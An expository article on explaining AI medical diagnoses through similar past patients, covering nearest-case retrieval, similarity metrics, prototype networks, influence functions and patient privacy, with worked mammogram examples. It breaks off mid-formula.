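# Explaining an AI diagnosis by similar past patients: case-based and prototype methods and how they compare with clinical reasoning

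## What it means to explain a diagnosis by similar cases

Case-based explanation accounts for a computer's diagnosis by showing past patients who resemble the new one. It comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that developed in the 1980s around programs that solved new problems by looking up old ones. Developers now also use it with neural networks that read medical images.

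For example, a woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) shows a mass. A program scores the mass 0.91 on a scale from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant) and displays images of three earlier patients' masses, all found to be cancerous on biopsy. The radiologist has to decide whether this woman also needs a biopsy, and the three images are the only explanation provided with the score. How useful they are depends on how the program selected them and what went into the score.

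### How a program finds a similar scan

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, here benign and malignant. The image classifier in this example is a neural network, which uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn the brightness of the pixels into a score. The result depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train the network on scans whose diagnosis they already know. For each mass, the training program compares the network's score with the biopsy result and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through thousands of masses, the scores fit the biopsy results fairly well. Developers do not have to define a spiculated margin, the spiky outline that makes radiologists suspect cancer. If spiky outlines help separate benign from malignant masses, training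 adjusts the weights so that these outlines affect the score.

The weights also come to respond to anything else that separates the groups. Suppose that films from the hospital's cancer clinic carry a small lead letter in the corner and films from its screening unit do not. The letter then predicts cancer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. Such a feature is called a shortcut. The usual test of accuracy, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), can miss it. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant mass gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network that relied on the lead letter could reach a high AUROC on any set of test films from the same hospital.

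Near the end of the chain, the network has boiled the scan down to a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. This list is the scan's embedding. In a simple design only one short step remains. With *z* for the embedding, the network computes

score = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *z*, *w* · *z* is the sum of the products, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1.

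Because an embedding is a list of numbers, a program can compute the distance between two scans. It subtracts one list from the other entry by entry, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. With only two numbers per scan, a new mass at (0.9, 0.2) is 0.14 from a past mass at (0.8, 0.3) and 0.94 from one at (0.1, 0.7). The program draws similar cases from the case library, which stores past patients with their diagnoses. It embeds every scan in the library once, embeds the new scan when it arrives, and sorts the past cases by their distance from the new one, closest first. The first is called the nearest case, and the radiologist's screen shows the top three.

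The formula for the score does not include any past patient. Earlier patients shaped the weights during training, but the trained network would still give this mass 0.91 if the case library were deleted.

### Evidence, description and prompt

The three masses on the screen could provide evidence about this woman, describe how the model reached 0.91, or prompt the radiologist's own memory. People can easily think a display does one of these things when it does another.

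Similar past cases are evidence for a diagnosis if the world is regular and similar problems have similar solutions, which Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, gives as the first tenet of case-based reasoning. If past masses with the same outline and density as a patient's usually turned out to be cancer, that is a reason to biopsy the patient's mass, regardless of what a network computed. The strength of that reason depends partly on the mix of cases in the library. If nine in ten stored masses are malignant, three chosen at random would all be malignant about 73% of the time (0.9³), so retrieving three cancers is weak evidence. If half are malignant, this would happen by chance only one time in eight, so the same result is stronger evidence.

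A description of the model, by contrast, has to identify what produced the 0.91, whether or not the comparison makes medical sense. If the score came from the lead letter, a correct description will bring up films with lead letters. The radiologist would want to know about that because diagnosing from the letter is bad medicine.

Aamodt and Plaza (1994) open *Case-Based Reasoning*, their survey of the field, with a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier. He uses the old diagnosis and treatment to work out the new ones. A displayed case could likewise remind a radiologist of a past patient, though how far doctors diagnose from remembered patients is a question for psychology. She would then be helped by the patient she remembers, who need not be in the library. Aamodt and Plaza add that the physician must be reminded by important symptoms, not by something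 like the patient's hair colour. Being reminded by the lead letter on a mammogram would fail this condition too.

Each of the three can succeed while the other two fail. Suppose the network scored the mass by the letter, while a separate search program chose the three past masses by the outline and density that radiologists had noted in their reports. The biopsies of those masses would be decent evidence about the woman, but they would have played no part in the network's score of 0.91. If the user were a trainee in her first week, the cases also couldn't remind her of patients she had seen herself.

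Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier replaces the network. This program gives a new scan the majority diagnosis of the closest stored cases, so the display describes the computation exactly when it shows the three masses. But if the distances are small only because all four films carry the letter, which this woman's hospital prints on every film, the three biopsies have no bearing on her diagnosis. And because the masses look nothing alike, they don't remind the radiologist of any past patient.

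Or suppose a programming fault makes the screen show three randomly chosen malignant masses. They provide no evidence about the diagnosis and do not show how the model reached its score. But one of them reminds the radiologist of an earlier patient whose alarming mass proved to be fat necrosis, a harmless change in damaged fatty tissue that can follow surgery. She asks her current patient about operations, learns of one on the same breast two years ago, and reaches the right diagnosis, even though the model's score is still 0.91.

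Developers can use the case library to check whether similar cases support a diagnosis, and the model to check whether those cases describe how it reached that diagnosis. How the cases prompt a clinician's thinking depends on the clinician, so only an experiment with clinicians can measure it.

### Faithful and post hoc explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model arrived at its output. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the prediction and played no part in it. *A practical exploration of the convergence of case-based reasoning and explainable artificial intelligence* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2024) contrasts post hoc methods with ante hoc ones, in which the model is inherently open to inspection. The nearest-neighbour classifier is ante hoc. Prototype networks are intended to be ante hoc too, and they score a scan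 against stored points usually tied to real training cases or image patches. The paper on one such network, *Proto-Caps*, includes a test of whether the explanation underlies the classification.

A post hoc explanation can still be faithful. The mammogram display is post hoc, and whether it is faithful depends on how someone interprets it. The display does show the three library cases whose embeddings lie closest to that of the new case. This gives some information about the model, because the score depends only on the embedding, so two masses with close enough embeddings must get nearly the same score. But it would be false to conclude that the model called the new mass malignant because those three were malignant. The pictures have no caption, so the radiologist has to interpret them herself, and the false interpretation is probably the more natural one.

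A common alternative is the heat map, which colours the regions of the scan that most affected the score but doesn't show what about them mattered. Similar cases show whole masses with known outcomes, but if three mammograms share an outline, a density, a breast size and a lead letter with the new one, nothing on the screen shows which resemblance mattered. Pradeep and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they say that complete cases let users fully understand the logic behind a decision, and that measures of single features may not.

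### The first case-based systems in medicine

Aamodt and Plaza trace case-based reasoning to Roger Schank's theory of how new problems remind people of earlier episodes. They say the first program that could be called a case-based reasoner was CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built in Schank's group at Yale. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

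Their survey also describes the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise, retain. For the mammogram, a full cycle would retrieve the most similar past masses, reuse their diagnosis as a proposal for the new one, revise the proposal if the biopsy contradicts it, and retain the new mass with its biopsy result for the next patient. The display on the radiologist's screen performs only the first step. Leake reported in 1996 that many developers could not automate the adaptation of old solutions, so they settled for systems that retrieved a case and left the rest to the user. In *Clinical prediction with localized modeling using similarity-based cohorts*, Cohen, McCall-Junkin and Brunson (2024) similarly distinguish traditional case-based reasoning, which gives the retrieved cases to a human who decides, from nearest-neighbour methods, which average the outcomes or take a vote.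 They add that researchers have proposed many measures of similarity, dispute them, and rarely compare them systematically.

Two medical programs of the 1980s used far more than a distance measure and a sorted list of cases. PROTOS, which Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter built at the University of Texas, learned to classify hearing disorders. The *Audiology Database*, which Porter donated to other researchers in 1987, holds 200 training cases and 26 test cases. In *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains*, Porter, Bareiss and Holte argued that stored examples suit fields whose general theory is too weak to support explicit rules. PROTOS grouped patients by diagnosis and ranked those in each group by how typical they were. It linked individual findings to the diagnoses they suggested, and it linked patients who differed in only a few features. When a user entered a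 finding that was not yet in the system, PROTOS prompted the user to explain how it related to what was already stored.

In *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning*, Koton (1988) built CASEY, a program for heart disease, on top of an existing program that contained a causal model of the heart and circulation. CASEY used this model to check every comparison between patients. In Koton's example, CASEY retrieved the case of Mary, aged 67, to compare with a new patient, Oprah, aged 77. A patient description had about 40 features, and the two women shared many of them, including unstable angina and breathlessness on exertion. However, Mary's electrocardiogram showed a strain pattern and Oprah's did not. In the causal explanation of Mary's case, that pattern was evidence for a thickened left ventricle.

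A program that only measured similarity would have ignored this or scored the two patients as slightly less alike. CASEY searched the causal model for other findings that support a thickened left ventricle, and Oprah had two, a different sign on the electrocardiogram and an enlarged left ventricle on the chest X-ray. So CASEY kept the thickened ventricle in her explanation and replaced the evidence for it. If it had been unable to repair a difference this way, it would have rejected the match and worked from the causal model alone. After solving a case, CASEY stored the patient and gave extra weight in later matching to the findings that had played a part in the causal explanation. In a second 1988 paper, *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations*, Koton reported that the technique reached the same solution with, on average, a hundredth of the effort.

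Koton argued that case-based systems need the checking step because, without a model, only coincidence justifies the belief that an old patient's solution will be valid for a new one. She still let CASEY generalise over features that the causal model ignored, because the model was incomplete. It did not use a patient's sex, for example, although sex is relevant to heart disease. She reasoned that irrelevant features would do little harm because they appear at random, while important ones recur. That assumption fails for a shortcut such as the lead letter, which recurs as regularly as any symptom.

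In 1996, Leake listed user acceptance among the main problems that case-based reasoning could ease. He wrote that neural networks could not explain their decisions and that rule-based programs had to point to rules users might not understand or accept, whereas a case-based system could show users the actual prior cases as "compelling support" for its conclusions. Leake (2022) was more guarded, writing that presenting cases had seemed a natural way to explain since the field's early days, but that no method of explanation would be a panacea.

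The original hope was about programs that derived their answers from the cases they displayed. The program built Oprah's causal explanation from Mary's, so Mary's record showed a doctor where the answer came from, and the causal model had already been used to test whether the two women were alike in the ways that mattered. Three masses displayed beside a neural network's score don't show where the score came from, and no causal model has tested whether the similarities matter. Aamodt and Plaza called retrieval without explicit medical knowledge "knowledge-poor" and thought it suited fields where such knowledge is very hard to obtain. The step from the old systems to the new display came in 1999, when Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed a way to find similar cases for models, including neural networks, that do not reason from cases.

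## Finding the past patients nearest to a new scan

In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) used the trained model to measure how similar two patients are. Their neural network predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It did not store the training patients' data, but a developer could run each patient's data through it again and record how it responded. Two patients counted as similar if the network responded to them in similar ways.

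*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes the procedure. For each training patient, the program records the activations of the network's hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes between the input and the prediction. This list of numbers is the patient's embedding. When a new patient arrives, the program records that patient's embedding and computes its Euclidean distance, the same distance used in the mammogram example, to every stored embedding. It then returns the *k* closest patients, where the developer chooses *k*.

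Training made the network respond more strongly to the measurements that helped it predict death, so distances between its activations give those measurements more weight. If the program had compared the patients' records directly, a difference in a measurement unrelated to dying of pneumonia would have counted as much as a difference in one that matters.

The method also works for decision trees. A decision tree sends each patient through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the patient is over 65, until the patient reaches an endpoint called a leaf. In *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues summarise that cases in the same leaf count as similar. These cases also all get the same prediction.

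According to Keane and Kenny, the 1999 paper reported no user trials and no detailed results. They surveyed 1,102 papers and found 34 in which a network made the prediction and a separate case-based program explained it. Those 34 papers described 21 systems. Fewer than five of the papers they surveyed reported adequate tests of the explanations on users.

### Image search in pathology and radiology

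The same search works on images, but in pathology the main obstacle is their size. A digitised tissue slide can be 100,000 pixels on each side, and a tumour may be only 100 pixels across, about a millionth of the slide's area. Hegde, Hipp and colleagues therefore built SMILY, a search tool that compares small patches instead of whole slides (*Similar image search for histopathology*, 2019).

SMILY cuts the slides into patches of 300 by 300 pixels, and a network reduces each patch to an embedding of 128 numbers. Tissue on a slide has no fixed orientation, so the program also stores embeddings of the rotated and mirrored versions, eight in all. When a pathologist draws a box around a region of a new slide, the program embeds that region and returns the stored patches whose embeddings are closest in Euclidean distance. It drops any result within 1,000 pixels of another so the pathologist doesn't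 get several views of the same spot.

Hegde and colleagues built SMILY, a search tool for pathology images, using a network trained only on other kinds of pictures. The network learned from about 500 million pictures of dogs, trees, manufactured objects and so on, in sets of three. Two pictures in each set belonged to the same class, and training moved their embeddings closer to each other than to that of the third. The resulting distances also worked fairly well for tissue. When the query came from a prostate slide, at least one of the top five results showed the same kind of structure, such as an artery or a nerve, 62.0% of the time, compared with 44.2% for an older method that used hand-designed image features. Pathologists who did not know where the results came from scored how well the structures matched, giving SMILY's results an average of 62.1 out of 100 and randomly chosen patches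 26.8.

When the library covered prostate, breast and colon, the top five results included the right structure for 65.3% of queries, but the right structure from the right organ for only 40.0%. Whether an artery from the colon is a good match for an artery from the prostate depends on what the pathologist wants to know. Hegde and colleagues point out that two images can also be similar in their stain or in the lesion they show, and that the program has no information about which similarity the user wants.

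In 1999, Caruana and colleagues used the model whose prediction needed explaining to measure the distances between patients. SMILY, by contrast, makes no prediction, so its results contain no information about any cancer classifier a hospital might run beside it.

Developers have built similar tools for other specialties. In dermatology, *MedPMC* (2026) cites a pilot study by Sadeghi and colleagues that retrieved dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions) to help people interpret new ones. In radiology, *Content-based 3D Image Retrieval and a ColBERT-inspired Re-ranking for Tumor Flagging* (2025) covers three-dimensional scans and aims, among other things, to let radiologists look up reference cases with their reports and prognoses.

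*nnFoundation* (2026) tested how well several radiology networks retrieve tumours of the liver, colon, pancreas, lung and breast, without training any of them for the task. Each network produces features for many parts of a scan, and the developer has to pool them into one embedding. The study tried pooling by the average, maximum, median and standard deviation, and varied how much of the body the input covered. It reported only the best combination for each network. A hospital would have to choose a combination before knowing which works best on its own patients, so its results would probably be somewhat worse.

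The breast test in *nnFoundation* also corrected a flaw in an earlier benchmark by taking scans with and without tumours from the same dataset. The earlier benchmark had taken the two kinds from different datasets, so a search could have done well by picking up differences between the datasets, much as the mammogram network could do well by using the lead letter.

### Four metrics and four nearest cases

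A metric is a formula that measures how alike two embeddings are. Euclidean distance is one option, and using another can change which patients are retrieved for the same scan.

Suppose a mammogram network has embeddings of just two numbers, and the new mass lies at (3, 4). The network computes its score with the formula σ(*w* · *z* + *b*), where *w* = (0.9, 0.1) and *b* = −0.8. This gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 − 0.8 = 2.3, and σ(2.3) = 0.91. The case library holds four past masses:

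| Past case | Biopsy | Embedding | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | benign | (4, 3) | **1.41** | 0.96 | 24 |
| B | malignant | (6, 8) | 5.00 | **1.00** | 50 |
| C | malignant | (3, 1) | 3.00 | 0.82 | 13 |
| D | benign | (0, 15) | 11.40 | 0.80 | **60** |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the directions are the same. Case B lies in the same direction as the new mass but twice as far from the origin, so it is the best match by cosine similarity but only the third best by Euclidean distance. The dot product multiplies the embeddings entry by entry and adds the results, so it favours long embeddings. It selects case D, which is the farthest from the new mass.

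The method in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) selects case C. It first multiplies each activation by its weight in the predicted class, so that the distances depend on how much each number contributed to the prediction. For the new mass, the contributions are 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Case C has contributions of 2.7 and 0.1, which makes it the closest of the four, at a distance of 0.30. Case A is 0.91 away. In this network, the first number in the embedding contributes most to the prediction, and C matches the new mass exactly on that number.

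A radiologist would see a past patient with a benign mass if the search used Euclidean distance or the dot product, and one with a malignant mass if it used cosine similarity or weighted contributions, although the score is 0.91 in every case.

The Euclidean result also depends on how the embedding is scaled, and nothing in the score determines which scaling is right. Suppose a developer divides the second number in every embedding by ten and multiplies its weight by ten. Every product stays the same, so the network gives every possible scan the same score. But the new mass now lies at (3, 0.4), A at (4, 0.3) and C at (3, 0.1), and the nearest case is C. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that cosine similarity has a similar problem in certain linear models. For some of these models the similarities are not unique,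 and for others they depend on the regularisation, a penalty that developers add during training to keep the weights from growing too large. The proof does not cover deep networks, but Steck and colleagues expect the same problem there because developers combine several kinds of regularisation when training them.

The developer also has to choose which layer of the network to take the embedding from, because a deep network computes many lists of numbers on the way to its score and any of them can serve. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared layers and metrics on six datasets of images, texts and tables, none of them medical. They checked how often the nearest case belonged to the class that the model had predicted. They also merged the original classes at random into two larger ones, trained models on the merged classes, and checked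 how often the nearest case came from the same original class. This second test is like training a network to label tumours only as "benign" or "malignant" and then checking whether the nearest case is also the same type of tumour.

With cosine similarity on the last hidden layer, the nearest case had the predicted class 89% of the time and the right subclass 64% of the time. With all the hidden layers joined, the figures were 87% and 74%. A plausible reason is that the last layer keeps mostly the information that separates the classes, while earlier layers keep more of the detail within each class. Using all the layers therefore looks better for a radiologist who wants to see the same type of tumour.

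But another of their tests favored the last layer. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training cases by similarity twice, once with the trained network and once with a network whose weights were random. If the two rankings agree, the ranking cannot be describing what the network learned. When similarity was computed from all layers together, the two rankings correlated at more than 0.7 on some datasets. The last layer passed this test with both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Using all layers therefore found better matches but described the model less well, at least on those datasets. The dot product did poorly throughout, and on the last layer it found a case of the predicted class only 58% of the time. Comparing how each case would change the weights in training gave the best results, though this is closer to measuring influence than resemblance.

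The statement "These are the most similar past patients" therefore has a definite meaning only if the developer specifies which network, layer and metric the system used to compare the scans.

### What the nearest case says about the score

Suppose someone deletes case A from the library. The Euclidean display switches from a benign mass to a malignant one, because C is now the nearest, and the score stays at 0.91, just as it would without any library at all. (Retraining the network without case A is a different matter. That could change the weights, and influence functions try to estimate by how much.)

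Masses with close embeddings still get similar scores, and with Euclidean distance on the last layer it is possible to say how similar. For two embeddings *z* and *z*′,

|*w* · *z* − *w* · *z*′| ≤ ‖*w*‖ × ‖*z* − *z*′‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector and ‖*z* − *z*′‖ is the Euclidean distance. In the example ‖*w*‖ is about 0.9, so before σ squeezes them, the scores of the new mass and case A can differ by at most about 1.3. The actual difference is 0.8. Cosine similarity provides no such guarantee. Case B has a perfect cosine similarity of 1, and its score before squeezing is 5.4, compared with 2.3 for the new mass.

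Even a close match doesn't show that the score is right. The network gave case A a score of 0.96, but case A was benign.

Olsson and colleagues used errors like this one to check predictions. Their program retrieves the most similar past cases, runs the model on each, and reports the fraction it classified correctly. For the new mass, the three nearest cases by Euclidean distance are A, C and B, and the network was right about two of them. They tested the method on more than 1,900 faulty steel plates with a classifier that was right only a little over 70% of the time. The method found plates for which the classifier gave a high probability even though it had done badly on similar plates. A radiologist could use such a warning, but the library would have to consist of patients the network had not trained on. Networks usually do better on their training cases, so using those cases would make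 the fraction too high.

The nearest case may not be the most useful one to show. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, write that supplying only the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and that programs should select cases for how well they explain. Keane and Kenny describe one such approach, which selects a case closer than the new one to the boundary between the two diagnoses. In the example this could be case C, which was cancer even though the network scored it 0.88, slightly lower than the new mass. A radiologist may find this case more convincing than a cancer that looked far worse than her patient's mass.

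### Classifiers that compute the diagnosis from the cases

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the stored cases determine the output by majority vote. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Synthetic Biology* describes the method as a lazy learner because it only saves the data during training. It does all its computing when a new case arrives.

With *k* = 3 and Euclidean distance, the three nearest cases are A (benign), C (malignant) and B (malignant), so the classifier labels the new mass malignant. If C is deleted, D takes its place and the diagnosis changes to benign by two votes to one. The diagnosis also depends on *k*, since with *k* = 1 only A counts and the result is benign even with the full library. *Classification of schizophrenia patients based on resting-state functional network connectivity*, which applied the method to brain scans, set *k* by cross-validation, trying different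 values on patients held back from the library and keeping the best one.

*Classification of schizophrenia patients* also cites a mathematical guarantee that, as the number of stored cases grows without limit, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour method is at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. The guarantee is of little practical help to hospitals because they have a limited number of stored cases. According to *Wrapper Boxes*, nearest-neighbour classifiers have the advantage that a known set of training examples determines each decision, but classic methods like this one tend to be less accurate than neural networks.

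A developer can combine a neural network with nearest-neighbor voting, so that the network computes the embeddings and a vote among the nearest cases determines the prediction. Keane and Kenny distinguish these systems from the ones in their survey because the cases themselves produce the prediction. Showing all the cases that voted therefore faithfully represents the vote, but it does not explain why the network placed those cases near the new one.

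### Rare diseases, missing groups and wrong labels

A search for the nearest case always returns one, however far away it is. A scan at (60, 80) is more than 88 units from all four masses in the table, whereas the first scan was 1.41 from its nearest case, but the program would still display D as the nearest. Cosine similarity would be worse, because it would give the scan a perfect score of 1 with B, which lies in the same direction. If the display shows pictures without distances, the radiologist can't see the problem. The units are arbitrary, so showing the distance helps only if the radiologist knows what distance is normal. The program could instead report how the distance compares with the usual gap between a stored case and its own nearest neighbour.

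This problem is common with rare diseases. If the library has no case of a patient's disease, every retrieved case shows something else. If it has one, the other two cases can outvote it in a nearest-neighbour classifier with *k* = 3, even when it ranks first. Hegde and colleagues hope that image search will help with rare diagnoses by finding past patients whose treatment and outcome are known. Their test doesn't show how well this would work, because their library held the same number of patches for each kind of structure. In a real archive, patches of common structures would vastly outnumber those of rare ones and so have many more chances to land near the query.

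A group of patients can be rare in a library even when the disease is common. If a library of skin photographs contains few people with dark skin, the nearest case for a dark-skinned patient may be a light-skinned person with a similar lesion or a dark-skinned person with a different disease. A clinician comparing the photographs may notice a mismatch in skin colour, but may be unable to see a mismatch in age or previous surgery.

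The diagnoses in the library can also be wrong or missing. *Content-based 3D Image Retrieval* notes that few medical images have annotations and that the accompanying information is often inconsistent or removed for privacy. The pathologists who marked structures for the SMILY test worked to a standard of about 70% purity, so about 30% of an area marked "artery" could be something else. Hegde and colleagues used these marks only to grade the searches, but a hospital that displayed such labels would pass the errors on to its doctors.

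A wrong label affects the two types of system differently. If a clerk had recorded case C as benign, the nearest-neighbour classifier with *k* = 3 would classify the new mass as benign. The neural network would still give it 0.91, and the error would affect only the radiologist who saw the label. Retrieval can also help people find such errors. Keane and Kenny show a network that classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images were labelled "0" but looked like sixes, which made the source of the mistake fairly obvious.

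### Showing one patient's scan to explain another's

A displayed case shows part of a real person's medical record, and removing the name may not be enough to protect that person. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, cite studies that re-identified patients from brain scans and chest X-rays. Simkó (2026), in *MirrorNet*, trained a model that produced a recognisable likeness of a patient from a scan that was not in its training data. Simkó concludes that the law should treat medical scans as biometric data, like photographs of faces.

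*Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires an altered patient image to be intelligible, protect the patient's privacy, and keep the evidence that made it worth showing. The last two requirements conflict because the same pixels contain both the features that identify a person and the signs of disease.

Montenegro and Cardoso tried to separate a patient's identity from the signs of disease. Their network splits a chest X-ray into three lists of numbers: one for the patient's identity, one for the disease and one for everything else. During training, the program replaces one list with the corresponding list from another patient, generates a new image, and penalises the network if the other two lists have changed. This gradually makes the lists independent of each other. A second network, trained to produce identities unlike those of real patients, then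 generates an artificial identity, and the program draws a new X-ray with this identity and the original signs of disease.

The test of the method used 300 X-rays, about half of which showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A recognition network identified the patient in 77% of the original images and 11% of the altered ones. A second network's accuracy at detecting the effusion fell only from 82% to 78%. An earlier method from the same group had left 30% of the patients identifiable and lowered detection accuracy to 74%.

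These are good results, but both figures come from networks rather than radiologists. A stronger recognition program might identify more of the patients. Because the test of medical content covered only effusions, the method could have erased a small tumour from an image without lowering the 78% figure.

The altered image also no longer shows a real patient, because replacing the identity changes the shape of the torso. The diagnosis belongs to the original X-ray, and a doctor has to trust that the network kept everything relevant to that diagnosis. The altered image may not be the nearest case any more, because the search ranked the original and the classifier could place the new version elsewhere. A developer would need to embed it again and check.

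In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their scans, so the best match for a patient may be at a hospital that cannot release it, leaving the system with no real case to alter. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) proposes generating synthetic examples to show instead, and presents this as a proof of concept. Synthetic scans can also leak patient data. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user requests an ordinary brain scan from an image generator and receives a near-copy of a scan from the training data. A developer can guard against this by rejecting any synthetic scan that is too similar to a real one. The remaining scans do not belong to real patients, so a doctor cannot look up a biopsy result or the later course of the disease.

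## Cases that changed the output, as opposed to cases that resemble the patient

Deleting a past patient from the case library leaves the network's score at 0.91, but retraining the network without her could change that score. A training case is influential for a new scan if retraining without it would noticeably change the output for that scan. Koh and Liang used this counterfactual to explain neural networks' predictions in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

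A developer could measure how much a training case affected the score for a new scan by removing the case, retraining the network and scoring the scan again. Doing this for each of 10,000 training masses would take 10,000 training runs. Koh and Liang instead use the existing network to estimate each case's effect, with a technique from statistics called the influence function.

### How the influence function works

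The loss used in training is a number that measures the network's error, and it is small when the score fits the biopsy. A common loss for a malignant mass is −ln(score), which is 0.09 for a score of 0.91. For a benign mass it is −ln(1 − score), so the same score gives a loss of 2.41. The new patient has had no biopsy yet, so the developer computes her loss as if the network's diagnosis were correct.

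With *n* training cases, removing case *z* changes the loss on the new scan by approximately

(1/*n*) × ∇L(new) · *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

The gradient ∇L(*z*) holds one number for each weight in the network, the rate at which the loss on *z* would rise if that weight increased. It measures how strongly, and in which direction, this case pulls on the weights. A case the network already fits well has a gradient close to zero, so removing it takes away very little pull.

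The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying the gradient for the training case *z* by the inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, estimates how far the weights would move without *z*. They would move little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because a small move there would raise the loss on the other cases a lot, and further where few of them would be affected. The gradient for the new scan, ∇L(new), then converts this movement into a change in the scan's loss. If the weights move only in directions that don't affect this scan, *z* has no influence on it.

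A positive result means that removing the case would raise the loss. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), removing a case with positive influence should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with negative influence should raise it.

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For ResNet-50, a common image network with 25.5 million weights, it has about 650 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the full matrix by approximating the product of *H*⁻¹ and ∇L(new) once for each new scan. They then multiply the result by the gradient of each training case.

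Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, a method that takes less computation and does not use the Hessian. It tracks the loss on the new scan during training and attributes each change to the case the network was training on at the time. In practice, the developer saves copies of the weights at several stages of training. For each copy, a program computes ∇L(new) · ∇L(*z*) and multiplies it by the size of the training step. The score for *z* is the sum over the copies. However, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that TracIn keeps the training set fixed, so it estimates how much the training steps on a case contributed, which can differ from the effect of leaving that case out of training.

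### A near-duplicate with almost no influence

Suppose 100 training masses have the same embedding as the new mass, and no other training mass affects the score at that embedding. Biopsies found cancer in 91 of the 100. Training that minimises the loss will then give the new mass a score of 0.91.

If the developer removes one of the malignant masses and retrains, the score becomes 90/99, or 0.909. That mass was as similar to the new one as a case can be, yet removing it changed the score by only 0.001. If one of the nine benign labels is a clerk's mistake, removing that mass instead would raise the score to 91/99, or 0.919, which is ten times the change. The influence function predicts both scores to within 0.0001. The mislabelled mass has more influence because the network fits it badly, which makes its gradient ten times as large.

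A search for the nearest case can't distinguish these masses, because all 100 are at distance zero. TracIn would give each malignant mass equal credit for lowering the loss, although the network didn't need any particular one.

If the developer removed all 91 malignant masses, the score would fall to 0. A near-duplicate whose removal alone would barely change the score can therefore still fairly represent the group that produced it. This is a weakness of defining influence by removing one case at a time.

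A single case matters more when there are few like it. With only four such masses, three of them malignant, the score would be 0.75, and removing one malignant mass would lower it to 0.67. The influence function predicts 0.69. It is less accurate here because it assumes a very small change to the training data, and removing one case in four isn't a small change.

A training case can also influence the output without resembling the new scan. Suppose the patient's film has the lead letter in the corner, as do only a few training films, and one of those shows a benign mass that looks nothing like hers. Training on that film kept the network from giving the letter more weight. Without it, the network would give a higher score to every film with the letter, including hers.

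In a simple model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7, because the two were written so differently. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the influence calculation, every training 7 appeared to help the prediction and every 1 to harm it, which was wrong for many of the images.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

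Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing training images and retraining. For a simple model of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the check on larger networks. They took the 40 training images with the highest influence on a test image, removed each in turn, and briefly continued training the network without it. They then measured the correlation between the actual and estimated changes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

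On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 in a small network with 2,600 weights and 0.24 in ResNet-50. Without weight decay, a common form of regularisation, the small network's correlation fell to 0.41. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, most networks did better, with correlations above 0.6 for the highest-loss image, but ResNet-50 reached only 0.46.

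On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. This result is harder to interpret because the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on all the photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. Basu and colleagues also asked whether removing one photograph can significantly alter a model. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examined how researchers validate these estimates.

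*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the mismatch. The influence function assumes that training has found the single best set of weights. A deep network has many sets that fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. Retraining without a case can therefore produce different weights for reasons unrelated to that case. The usual calculation also adds a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, and this term keeps the estimated weights close to the original ones.

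Bae and colleagues worked out what the calculation approximates under these conditions. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

average *D*(new outputs, old outputs) − (1/*n*) L(*z*) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

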